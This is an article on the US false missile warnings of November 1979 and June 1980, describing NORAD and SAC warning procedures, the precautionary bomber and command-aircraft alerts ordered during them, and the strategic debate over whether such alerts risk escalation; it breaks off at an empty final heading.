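# Precautionary military alerts during false missile warnings, and the risk that they cause escalation

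## How missile warnings were checked, and what forces did while they were checked

A precautionary military alert is a step commanders take to protect their forces after receiving a warning of attack but before anyone knows whether it is true. In the best-known cases, in November 1979 and June 1980, screens at US military headquarters showed Soviet nuclear missiles on their way when the Soviet Union had launched none. Officers worked out fairly quickly that the screens were wrong, but fighters and a presidential command aircraft took off during the 1979 alarm, and bomber crews started their engines during the 1980 alarms.

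Nobody fired a weapon, and the argument since then has been about the protective steps themselves. A bomber with its engines running is more likely to escape an incoming missile, but it is also a little closer to being able to attack, and an opponent who notices may ready his own forces in response. Commanders face the same choice about whether to take protective steps when the first hint of an attack comes from an AI system whose output nobody has yet checked.

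### Four command posts and what each could see

Much of the public record on the warning system comes from two US senators who investigated the June 1980 alarms. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, describe four command posts:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, which judged whether North America was under attack
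- the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, which served the President and the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- the Alternate National Military Command Center at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, a stand-in for the Pentagon

Two kinds of sensor sent data directly to all four posts: satellites that detect the heat of a rocket motor, and the Pave Paws radars, which watch for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, including the big northern radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which would be the first radars to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. NORAD analysed these reports and sent the results to the other three posts.

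For a submarine attack, an officer at SAC could therefore compare data straight from the sensors with data from NORAD. For an attack by land-based missiles, he could still see the satellite data directly but had to rely on NORAD for the radar evidence. Accounts differ on what the Pentagon received. One passage of Marsh's master's thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Naval Postgraduate School, 1985), gives the arrangement the senators described, but another says the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie received only a summary from NORAD. The senators are probably right. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer output, so duty officers could notice when the sensors were detecting nothing.

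NORAD's computers constantly tested the outgoing line by sending messages in the same format as a real attack message, but with zeros for the number of missiles. Until the summer of 1980, NORAD's staff had no display of what they were sending. A fault between NORAD's analysis and the outgoing line could therefore put an attack on SAC's screen while NORAD's own screens stayed clear. A faulty chip caused this in June 1980.

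### Why two kinds of sensor had to agree

The northern radars of the early 1960s could provide about 15 minutes of warning, and the infrared satellites that followed gave the earliest notice, at 25 to 30 minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary.

Some events in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared signals similar to a rocket motor's, and engineers could not make the satellites' sensors less sensitive without risking a missed launch. Radars also produce false warnings. In 1960 a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack.

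The remedy was to require evidence from two different physical effects. The satellite detects heat and the radar tracks a solid object in flight, so something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a false reading in the other at the same time and place. Specialists call this "dual phenomenology", and Hart and Goldwater treat it as a fundamental part of the system's design. The Nautilus Institute describes US Strategic Command, which later took over SAC's nuclear role, using the same rule after the Cold War to grade possible missile events.

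Here, "confirmation" means evidence, from a source independent of the first warning, that the attack is or is not real. Two screens that show the output of the same computer do not confirm each other. A blank radar display can be good evidence that no missiles are coming, provided the radar should have detected something by then.

Waiting for the radar took time, and there was not much of it. A land-based missile needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union. Marsh puts the flight of a submarine missile at roughly 9 to 12 minutes, and in another passage at anywhere from 4 to 15, depending on where the submarine was and how it fired. The thesis also breaks the checking down into stages:

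1. Within about two minutes of launch, the satellites and their ground stations report a probable launch point and direction.
2. Computers take another half minute to grade the event as a threat or not.
3. A radar picks up the missile three to seven minutes after that.
4. NORAD's commander needs about half a minute to state high or low confidence.

A confirmed assessment therefore takes six to ten minutes. Marsh reserves the last three minutes of the flight for carrying out a launch order. That leaves the President 17 to 21 minutes to decide if the missile is land-based, and zero to three minutes if a submarine fired it from about a thousand miles out. These are round numbers from a model, not measurements, but the main problem does not depend on the exact values. Confirming a submarine attack could take nearly the whole flight.

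The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) concerns a false warning that William Odom received as military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. On 3 October 1979 the Pentagon woke Odom with a report of a submarine missile off Oregon. He told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

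### Three levels of emergency call

When a sensor or a screen indicated a possible launch, the command posts held a conference call. These calls had three levels, and the higher levels brought in more senior people. The table gives the purpose of each level and the counts that Hart and Goldwater published.

| Conference | Who took part | What it was for | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
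| Missile Display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluating the data, then closing the matter or passing it up | 1,544 routine; 78 possible threats | 2,159 routine; 69 possible threats |
| Threat Assessment | More senior officers too, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Judging the nature of the threat and ordering first steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the President | Deciding how to respond | 0 | 0 |

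Staff held more than four Missile Display Conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. During the call, NORAD's command director checked with the sensor sites and told everyone whether the launch threatened North America, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*. Meanwhile, NORAD's specialists looked for innocent explanations by checking whether the object was one of the roughly 4,000 already in orbit, whether the sun was active, and whether intelligence staff knew of a scheduled test.

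Marsh attributes the increase in these calls to more sensitive sensors that operators were still calibrating, more Soviet missile tests, and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs about when to hold a conference, so the increase is not evidence of greater danger. All 3,703 routine calls began with a physical event that a sensor had detected or with a change to the sensors themselves, so the counts leave out faults in computers and communications equipment. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that such a fault might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records before June 1980, so the estimate cannot be checked.

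A Threat Assessment Conference was much rarer and had effects beyond the call itself. Hart and Goldwater list four in the eighteen months. In October a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile (the call that woke Odom), in November simulated attack data got into NORAD's live computer, in March a Soviet training launch looked as if it might reach North America, and on 3 June the chip failed. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists five because it includes the repeat of the chip failure on 6 June. The senators' count looks more accurate, because a White House staff memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), reported that the repeat had not reached the level of a Threat Assessment Conference.

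These calls also took place before 1979. In *Daily Report Item*, Odom (1978) told Brzezinski about a seven-minute call that June, already the third of the year. A computer error in a radar system had caused it.

In March 1980, US forces responded to a missile warning before officers knew where the missiles would land. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) is an almost minute-by-minute account written for Brzezinski. Soviet missiles had been launched from near the Kuril Islands, which was not unusual, but one missile's possible paths included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30 in the evening. The conference opened at 9:32, and the President's airborne command post began to roll the same minute. Five minutes later the officers knew that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, and ended the call. Odom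 thought the conference might not have been necessary, but that calling it was prudent.

SAC had therefore acted two minutes before the senior officers started talking. Their call was meant to establish whether a threat was real, but it could also prompt some units to launch aircraft in case it was. Brown told Carter that on 3 June the Pacific Command launched its airborne command post "because a Threat Assessment Conference had been convened".

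Nobody had convened a Missile Attack Conference by October 1980, when Senators Hart and Goldwater issued their report. Their description of the conference differs slightly from the National Security Archive's. They wrote that it would bring in the President as a matter of course, whereas the Archive describes a call that NORAD's commander would start and in which the most senior participant would decide whether the President was needed.

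### The forces that moved

Because bombers could be destroyed on the ground, SAC kept a small share of them on ground alert, armed and fuelled on the runway with crews nearby, so that they could take off within minutes of a warning. Tankers, which refuel bombers in the air, stood ready with them. SAC did not wait for a conference before alerting these crews. Until the summer of 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of a missile attack. In his memorandum to Carter, Brown confirmed that SAC did so even when it knew the data to be ambiguous, "as a precautionary measure to ensure survivability". Survivability is the ability of forces and commanders to escape destruction in a first strike.

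Interceptors were US and Canadian fighter aircraft under NORAD's control. They could not stop a missile. *Continental Air Defense* (Herley, Payne and Marsh, 1994), a later government review, describes their job as detecting and intercepting Soviet bombers attacking over the North Pole. Sending them up on a missile warning presumably made sense as preparation for bombers that might follow.

The third group was the airborne command posts, aircraft from which commanders could direct forces if their headquarters on the ground were destroyed. The President and the Secretary of Defense had modified Boeing 747s, and SAC and the Pacific Command had their own airborne command posts. Hart and Goldwater explain that these aircraft were needed because submarine missiles could wreck much of the warning and command system within minutes, after which the country would depend largely on whatever had taken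 off in time.

All of this movement could follow from a false warning, meaning an indication of attack from a sensor, computer or analyst when no attack is under way. The term also covers cases like March 1980, when working sensors detected real missiles but there was no attack. A precautionary alert action, or precautionary step, is one that protects forces or command posts, is ordered before the warning is confirmed, and stops short of any use of force. Examples include starting a bomber's engines and getting a command aircraft off the ground.

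A show of force can involve the same aircraft as a precautionary alert, and the adversary sees only the aircraft, not the intent behind the order. A government that puts bombers on alert to impress an adversary needs the adversary to notice, while an officer who starts engines because of a warning light wants the bombers to survive and gains nothing from being watched.

Precautionary steps and launch orders are more firmly separated, because different people control them. Hart and Goldwater stress that alerting the crews did not automatically lead to an attack mission, which would have needed many further steps by senior civilian and military leaders. SAC's commander could order the bombers into the air to save them if NORAD judged that an attack was on its way, but Marsh explains that they would then fly to holding positions and wait for orders to attack or return. By contrast, a land-based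 missile cannot be recalled after launch, so launching one on an unconfirmed warning would start a war.

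## What was ordered during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980

US commanders ordered protective steps during three of the four false alarms that NORAD's computers produced between November 1979 and June 1980. During the other alarm, on 28 May 1980, the false numbers vanished after six seconds and nobody ordered any protective steps.

Most of the evidence about the orders comes from papers that officials wrote within weeks of the alarms. Defense Secretary Brown reported to President Carter in November 1979, and Odom (1979) passed the report to Brzezinski for the President in *NORAD False Alarm*. On 5 June 1980, Brzezinski (1980) sent Brown a fact sheet on the 3 June alarm that Carter had read that morning, and Brown reported to Carter again on 7 June. At NORAD, Budura (1980) listed the June events minute by minute in *3/6 June False Indications*.

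These men worked for the organisations whose conduct was in question, and Brown wanted to reassure the President. But they were writing classified papers for readers who could check the facts, and they included some embarrassing details. Senators Hart and Goldwater conducted a separate inquiry based on briefings and interviews. In 2023 the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces compared the June papers and found several contradictions among them.

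In November 1979, according to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack to test NORAD's computers fed its data into the live warning display, and NORAD never reproduced the failure. In May and June 1980, a faulty chip in the equipment that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages randomly put 2s where there should have been zeros.

Senators Hart and Goldwater put the first false display on 3 June at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while Budura gives 0525 in a time zone that nobody has identified. The times below use the senators' hour and Budura's minutes, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces does.

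| Alarm and time | Order | Who gave it | Data behind it | What officers already knew | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, exact time not stated | Ten interceptors take off | NORAD | Simulated mass attack on several command posts' screens | Within a minute: satellites and radars had detected nothing | Recall after a few minutes |
| 9 November 1979, exact time not stated | President's airborne command post takes off | Not stated | Same | Same | Not stated |
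| 3 June 1980, 02:27 | Crews to bombers and tankers, engines on | SAC's duty controller | 2, then 200, submarine missiles on SAC's screen | Sensors had detected nothing | Engines off about 02:29; crews released 02:58 |
| 3 June 1980, time uncertain | President's airborne command post taxis for take-off | Automatic on notification | Report of many submarine missiles | Sensors had detected nothing | Pentagon's senior watch officer held it on the ground |
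| 3 June 1980, 02:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off | Pacific Command | A Threat Assessment Conference had opened at 02:49 | NORAD had called the data false at 02:40 | Stayed in the air for several hours |
| 6 June 1980, two minutes after the first false display | Crews to bombers and tankers, engines on | SAC | 2,000 land-based missiles on SAC's screen | NORAD's computers had sent false numbers three days before | NORAD's denial after 3½ minutes; SAC's alert over after 17 |

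### 9 November 1979: the fighters and the President's aircraft

During the simulated attack, warning screens showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, and Brown told Carter that NORAD's display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD's system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The staff inside Cheyenne Mountain could not tell at first that the attack was a simulation, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the Deputy Director for Operations called a Threat Assessment Conference.

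Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who had their own lines to some of the sensors, noticed within sixty seconds that the information did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles on NORAD's display. Staff at NORAD noticed inconsistencies after about a minute. According to the National Security Archive, they later told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false.

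NORAD still alerted its interceptors and launched ten of them, and the President's airborne command post left Andrews Air Force Base, just outside Washington, without President Carter or Defense Secretary Brown on board. Brown confirmed the launches to Carter but did not say when they happened or which officer ordered the command post into the air. Doubts about the data arose within a minute, so the aircraft probably took off after that. Brown was pleased with how officers had evaluated the warning but less comfortable about the launches, and he told Carter that the procedures for launching the aircraft were under review.

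Popular accounts often include the bombers in the alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that missile crews went on heightened alert and that bomber crews went to their planes. According to a page from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which also published Wright's article, the bomber crews boarded and prepared for take-off. But Brown wrote to Carter that "no nuclear armed aircraft were activated" and that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any US nuclear forces.

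Brown's account is more reliable. He was writing to the President in a secret report, less than two weeks after the event, about something that hundreds of crew members would have remembered. The popular accounts came decades later, and their writers may have confused November with June, when bomber crews did board. The State Department also told NATO allies that no strategic nuclear units had moved towards a higher alert, but Pentagon officials had helped to clear that message, so it adds little independent support.

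Brown's account, in which the alert was not increased in November, is still puzzling. SAC's duty officer had standing instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack, and his screens showed a huge one. In June SAC sounded the alarm within about two minutes, on thinner evidence. The November duty officer may have held back because the satellite data contradicted his screens. Or Brown may not have counted crews waiting in their aircraft as an increased alert, although his wording is hard to read that way. The bomber crews were probably not alerted, but SAC's record of its November orders would settle the question.

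### How long the November alarm lasted

Brown told Carter that officers had conclusively judged the threat false "in less than six minutes". The Air Force Historical Foundation puts the time at eight minutes, and Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it at three.

These figures may all be roughly right, because they seem to measure different things. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, test data flowed into the operational system for three minutes, and NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the data appeared. The magazine's three minutes, which it calls the time NORAD took to realise and correct the error, match the time the data was flowing. Brown's six minutes run from the first alarm to the judgement reached on the conference call. On this reading, the officers on the call reached their judgement about two minutes before NORAD's formal assessment.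 There was a similar gap in June, when NORAD called the data false fourteen minutes before it gave its formal answer.

The shortest time is the important one for the take-offs. Brown's first doubts arose in less than a minute, but no account describes anyone stopping the fighters or the command aircraft because of them.

### What the allies were told about the fighters

The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), sent on 28 November, gave its NATO mission talking points on the alarm. It said that a small number of air defence aircraft had taken off "because of an alert prior to that time", that they carried no nuclear weapons, and that commanders recalled them within a few minutes.

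According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan, the Stanford political scientist whose *The Limits of Safety* is the standard study of these accidents, objected that there had been no earlier alert. Sagan is right if the cable meant that an unrelated alert had sent the fighters up. Brown's report to Carter attributes the scramble to the false alarm and mentions no other cause.

On a more charitable reading, "that time" could mean the moment when commands identified the data as false, which the previous sentence says took less than six minutes. The alert would then be the false alarm itself, during its first few minutes, and the phrase would be accurate, though clumsy. But a diplomat reading the cable aloud to allies could easily have given the impression that Sagan criticised, and the talking points also left out the President's command aircraft. Washington was trying to hold the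 alliance together for a December decision on new missiles in Europe, and two weeks earlier Moscow had complained about the alarm.

### Six seconds on 28 May 1980

The chip first failed on 28 May. SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the northern radars, and at almost the same time the screen at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. NORAD and the Pentagon saw nothing unusual. Brown said nobody took alert action because the display was brief. NORAD began a technical investigation.

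SAC's instructions made no exception for short displays. But on 3 and 6 June SAC's staff took about two minutes to raise the alarm after the first false number appeared. The missiles displayed on 28 May disappeared from the screen long before staff working at that speed would have acted. The delay filtered out short false displays, although nobody seems to have designed it to do so.

NORAD's engineers later blamed all three incidents on the same component, a chip that turned zeros into 2s. They were probably right, but as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces points out, this fault does not quite explain a display of 9,000 missiles, or the six missiles that the Pentagon's screen showed on 6 June.

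### 3 June 1980, minute by minute

At 02:21 the Pentagon's display showed some missiles that did not threaten North America, then cleared within seconds. At 02:25 SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200.

According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC's staff then called NORAD, which replied that it had no indication of any launch. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces notes that no other account mentions this call, and that officers would normally have had such an exchange during a Missile Display Conference, which did not open until 02:39. If the call took place when the senators say it did, SAC's duty controller ordered the engines started after NORAD had given that reply. Even if it didn't, he gave the order despite direct satellite and submarine-radar data that showed no missiles. SAC's rules called for the order in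 either case.

He sounded the klaxon alarm at 02:27. According to the fact sheet that Brzezinski forwarded, the crews of the bombers, tankers and SAC's own airborne command posts went to their aircraft and started their engines. NORAD declared "all clear" one minute later. SAC's commander then told the crews to shut down the engines but stay on board. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* tentatively matches this order to a change of posture that Budura recorded at 02:29. If that is right, the engines ran for at most two minutes, and some crews may barely have started them.

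In his memorandum to Carter for the Department of Defense, Brown left out the engine shutdown. He wrote that SAC's alert ended 33 minutes after the first false display, and a reader with no other source would think the bombers had kept their engines running for half an hour. Carter had already seen the fact sheet, which mentioned the shutdown.

The false data returned while the crews sat in their aircraft. At 02:31 SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. No account describes SAC restarting the engines at this point, so this larger warning had less effect than the warning of two submarine missiles six minutes earlier. At 02:37 the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 submarine missiles, and at 02:39 its duty officer opened a Missile Display Conference. Shortly afterwards the screen changed to 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly already landed. NORAD assessed the data as false at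 02:40.

By then nobody at the command posts seems to have believed in an attack. The senators' interviews gave three reasons:

- the sensors had detected no missiles
- the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack
- different command posts were receiving quite different numbers

#### The President's aircraft

The crew of the President's airborne command post at Andrews received word of a possible attack by many submarine missiles and automatically began preparing for an emergency launch. By the time the aircraft had taxied into position, the missiles had disappeared from the Pentagon's screens, and the senior watch officer there told the crew to hold.

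The fact sheet gives no time for the order to hold the aircraft. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces places it at the start of the alarm, between 02:25 and 02:29, when submarine missiles appeared on SAC's screen and then disappeared. But the officer who held the aircraft was watching the Pentagon's consoles, and Brown wrote that no other command centre displayed a warning when SAC's began. Submarine missiles appeared on the Pentagon's consoles at 02:37 and gave way to land-based ones a few minutes later. The order fits that moment better. If this later timing is right, the aircraft was taxiing about ten minutes after NORAD's "all clear".

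#### The conference that launched an aircraft

At 02:49 the Pentagon's duty officer upgraded the call to a Threat Assessment Conference. Nobody has explained this convincingly. Hart and Goldwater wrote that he did it "as a way of terminating the incident" and to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces calls that explanation too generous and asks why the officers could not have closed the matter before holding any conference. According to Brown, the upgrade came with a request for a NORAD assessment, but NORAD had given one nine minutes earlier.

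The officer may have wanted a formal verdict from a meeting with senior people before he closed the incident. A Threat Assessment Conference was a poor way to get one, because other commands had standing orders to protect themselves when it opened. The Pacific Command was one of them, and its airborne command post took off at 02:51, 23 minutes after NORAD's "all clear" and 11 minutes after NORAD had called the data false.

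Accounts differ on whether NORAD confirmed that there was no threat before or after the aircraft took off. Hart and Goldwater wrote that NORAD's commander confirmed this while the aircraft was preparing to leave, and that it took off afterwards as part of the continuing reaction to the conference. Budura recorded NORAD's formal "no" at 02:54, three minutes after the take-off, but even by Budura's times NORAD had judged the data false before the conference began. The National Security Archive agrees with the senators on the order of events and describes the reasons for the launch as mysterious. Brown's explanation, that the Pacific Command launched the aircraft because a conference had been convened, is probably sufficient.

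Meanwhile, at 02:53, the Atlantic Command mistakenly reported indications of submarine missiles. The source of the report is unclear, since no sensor had detected anything. Someone may have misheard the call or repeated a number from another post.

The conference ended at 02:57. SAC ended its alert a minute later and the crews went back to their barracks. The Pacific aircraft stayed in the air for several hours. No interceptors took off this time, and Budura noted that NORAD had not notified its alert aircraft. The National Security Archive takes this as a sign that NORAD had learned from the November false alarm. A simpler explanation is that NORAD's own screens had shown no missiles, so its staff had nothing to react to.

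*The New York Times* reported on 18 June that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert and that submarine crews had received word. The Pentagon's fact sheet includes neither detail. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright 2016) similarly describes missile launch officers standing by for launch orders, but neither Brown's memorandum nor the senators' report mentions missile crews. The newspaper may have had a good source, and the official writers had little reason to volunteer the information, so it remains unclear whether these crews were alerted.

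### 6 June 1980: seventeen minutes for a known fault

NORAD had spent the three days after the alarm looking for the fault. Its staff modified the software to catch any repeat of the false messages. According to Hart and Goldwater, the staff also ran the computers in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping that the error would come back so that they could trace it. The error came back, and the modification failed to stop it.

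The senators put this at 3:38 p.m. Washington time. Budura's log starts at 1949, which would be 3:49 p.m. in Washington if he was using Greenwich time. The eleven-minute gap has no known explanation. The intervals between events matter more, and Budura's and Brown's accounts of those fit together well.

SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's screen showed six, and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC sounded its klaxon, and crews again went to their aircraft and started the engines. The Pentagon opened a Missile Display Conference in the same minute. NORAD reported that the sensors were detecting nothing, and it gave its formal "no" three and a half minutes after the first display. The conference closed about half a minute later. The false numbers continued to appear for another ten minutes.

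SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display. The alert lasted about 15 minutes, more than 13 of them after NORAD's denial. At some point before it ended, SAC told the crews to turn off their engines but kept them on board. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* argues that the delay in ending the alert is hard to justify, and that someone should have hesitated before sounding the klaxon at all, when everybody knew that the system was generating false messages.

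SAC's officers had one reasonable excuse for waiting to release the crews. False numbers kept arriving until three minutes before the alert ended, and an officer might want a clear screen first. The decision to sound the klaxon is harder to defend. According to the National Security Archive, SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon had set up a continuous telephone connection after the 3 June alarm so that they could identify false displays quickly. SAC's staff could therefore have asked NORAD directly in the two minutes before they sounded the alarm. NORAD should have warned SAC that it was trying to reproduce the fault that afternoon, but neither Brown nor the senators say whether it did.

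Fewer forces moved than on 3 June. According to the White House staff memorandum written that day, the President's command aircraft did not move and only "some" SAC crews started their engines. Brown and the senators describe the alert crews in general as doing so. The memorandum's author was probably passing on early information. The Pentagon's staff did not upgrade the conference to a Threat Assessment Conference this time, so the Pacific Command had no cue to launch its aircraft. Brown wrote that nobody took any further alert action after NORAD's denial.

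### Which alarm woke Brzezinski?

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the 1996 memoir of Robert Gates, who had worked on Carter's National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA. Gates heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski by telephone at three in the morning and told him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked him to confirm the attack and to check that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back and said the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call the President, Odom called a third time and said that other warning systems had detected no launches.

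The National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979 in its 2012 collection, and Gates's account ends with exercise tapes in a computer, which also points to November. But the call's reported time, 3 a.m., does not fit that date. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., and NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of press coverage, also puts it in the morning. Colorado is only two hours behind Washington, so a time zone mix-up cannot explain a difference of about six hours. UPI (2019) does put the alarm at 3 a.m., but its writer may have taken that time from the story of the phone call.

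Wright dates the call to 3 June 1980, and here the hour fits. The numbers fit fairly well too, since the June screens went from 200 missiles to 2,020. Odom certainly followed the June alarm, and the National Security Archive quotes him as writing of the Pentagon's conference, "I monitored the call last night – eerie". But if he was writing to Brzezinski, the remark is strange, because on Wright's date he would have woken Brzezinski three times that night. The timing is also awkward, because the Pentagon normally brought Odom into Threat Assessment Conferences, and the one on 3 June opened nine minutes after NORAD had called the data false. Unless somebody rang him earlier, he would have joined too late to report a growing attack.

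The report of a missile off Oregon on 3 October 1979, which woke Odom at 4 a.m., is another candidate. Odom (1979) wrote to Brzezinski that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that he thought the duty officer should by rights have started a different kind of call, which would have included Brzezinski, Brown and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon's officers considered starting one. But Brzezinski evidently learned about the episode from Odom's memorandum, and the report was of one missile, not 2,200.

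None of the three dates fits the whole story. June is the most likely because of the hour and the numbers, and Brzezinski or Gates could easily have given the wrong cause when they told the story years later. Brzezinski may also have combined his memories of two frightening nights. The call may well have happened, but it is weak evidence about 9 November and does not show that anyone came within a minute of calling Carter that day. Press reports at the time, based on Pentagon briefings, said that officers had not thought the November warning urgent enough to notify top officials.

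## The case for acting before a warning is confirmed

On 13 June 1980, a week after the second June alarm, Defense Secretary Brown wrote to President Carter again, this time to suggest how officials should answer questions about the false alerts. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) is the clearest official defence of SAC's actions. Senators Hart and Goldwater reached much the same conclusion in October. The case has five parts. Brown and the senators did not state the second, but strategists had argued for it two decades earlier.

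1. Bombers on ground alert survive an attack only if they move on warning, so any warning must raise their readiness.
2. A country whose bombers are safe is under less pressure to launch its missiles early.
3. Starting engines and launching command aircraft does not begin an attack.
4. Commanders can undo these steps if the warning is false.
5. People check the warning and stop anything further.

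Brown wanted to reassure the public, but six days earlier, in the Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, he had told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that he wanted to fix it with "a minimum of publicity". His case is strongest for starting the bombers' engines and weakest for launching aircraft.

### Why the bombers could not wait

In the 1950s and 1960s SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. Brown explained to Carter that SAC now kept its bombers on the ground because warning had become good enough to give them time to escape. The drawback was that SAC had to raise their readiness "on any missile warning indication", even one that looked absurd afterwards. Hart and Goldwater agreed that sending out the crews was "a prudent step", because the aircraft would have very few minutes to get away.

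Precautionary alerts made sense against submarine missiles because bombers that waited for confirmation would probably still have been on the runway when the missile landed. In 1960, according to Time's *To SAC, the Klaxon Is a Call to Arms*, a third of SAC's bombers stood on ground alert and could take off within 15 minutes. Crews may have been faster by 1980, but a submarine missile needed only about 9 to 12 minutes to arrive, and officers took six to ten of those minutes to confirm it.

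Some bombers would have been caught on the ground even if their crews had started the engines early. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter (1958) thought ground alert looked good against an attack by bombers, much less good against long-range missiles and "not good at all" against missiles from the sea. Starting the engines early improved a bomber's chances of escaping a submarine's missiles, but those chances were still not good.

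Land-based missiles took about 30 minutes to arrive, which left around 20 even after a slow confirmation. On 6 June SAC's screen showed only land-based missiles, and NORAD gave its formal denial in three and a half minutes. The crews could have stayed in their barracks until then and still got away. SAC also had direct lines to the satellites and to the radars that watched for submarine missiles. These were detecting nothing, though a competent attacker would also have fired from submarines to catch the bombers before they left.

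The Air Force soon gave up the strictest version of Brown's claim. By October, SAC had told its duty officer to compare the sensors' own data with NORAD's under most conditions before alerting the crews. Hart and Goldwater listed this among the more significant improvements. The change would have been reckless if bombers had to move on any indication. The survivability argument justifies moving before confirmation is complete, but not skipping a check that takes seconds.

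### Whether safe bombers take the pressure off the missiles

Wohlstetter thought that a commander could launch a bomber on much weaker evidence than he would need to fire a missile, because only the bomber can come back. Under a procedure called fail-safe, bombers returned to base unless they received a further order to attack.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why this difference matters. He argued that an accident leads to war only if leaders decide that waiting is too dangerous. A leader who expects to lose his weapons if he hesitates will feel pressure to use them on a false alarm, and he will assume that his opponent feels the same pressure. If his weapons are safe, he can look for better evidence, and an opponent who knows this can be less nervous too. On this reasoning, sending crews to their aircraft on a false warning is a small burden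 that gives the President more time.

But getting bombers off their bases does not protect missiles in silos. The Air Force had wanted missiles it could launch within minutes, and the Minuteman was the result (National Security Archive, 2019). In the late 1970s, US planners added an option to fire these missiles while Soviet ones were still in flight. Odom objected in the autumn of 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" for this, according to the National Security Archive. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of high alert, thought the option weakened an older safeguard, which was to confirm that an attack was in progress or had already landed.

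Peter Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping the land-based missiles, denies that the pressure to launch them was ever strong. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, he argues that the United States would ride out almost any attack, assess the damage and then decide how to respond. He relies partly on unnamed former senior officers. He may well be right about what a president would choose, but Odom was objecting to an option that planners had already put in the war plan, and a frightened president could have chosen it.

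Schelling's argument also raises doubts about ground alert. He favoured forces that survive without any warning, such as missile submarines, because a force that depends on a quick reaction poses "an awful choice" at each warning. If submarines at sea can already retaliate, saving the bombers does less to relieve the pressure to act quickly. But submarines need somebody alive to send them orders, and Wohlstetter saw communication as a severe problem for every mobile weapon. An airborne command post may therefore do more than a squadron of bombers to let a president wait. Unfortunately, command posts were also the aircraft that took off during the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980.

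### Starting engines and starting a war

Brown wrote that the June measures were not "even the beginning" of a retaliatory attack, and that SAC's crews often practised starting their engines. He was right about the bombers, which did not taxi on either day and could not attack without separate orders.

A bomber escaping an attack was harder to distinguish from one beginning an attack when SAC still launched its bombers on doubtful warnings, because both flew the same route as far as the fail-safe point. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes the procedure under General Power, who commanded SAC in the late 1950s and early 1960s. If unidentified shapes appeared on the northern radars, Power or a deputy could put one of SAC's war plans into operation. The alert crews then flew towards their targets by way of the fail-safe point, and SAC expected to know long before they got there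 whether the alarm was false.

Brown found the comparison with the years when armed bombers were always in the air comforting, because starting engines is a much smaller step. Schelling would have disagreed with that ranking. He argued that even if flying armed bombers around the clock caused more accidents than keeping them on the runway, it could make accidental war less likely, because leaders with some bombers already safe in the air have less reason to rush. By that reasoning, the ground alert of 1980 was more worrying, since it depended on a hurried reaction to every warning.

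### What commanders could and could not take back

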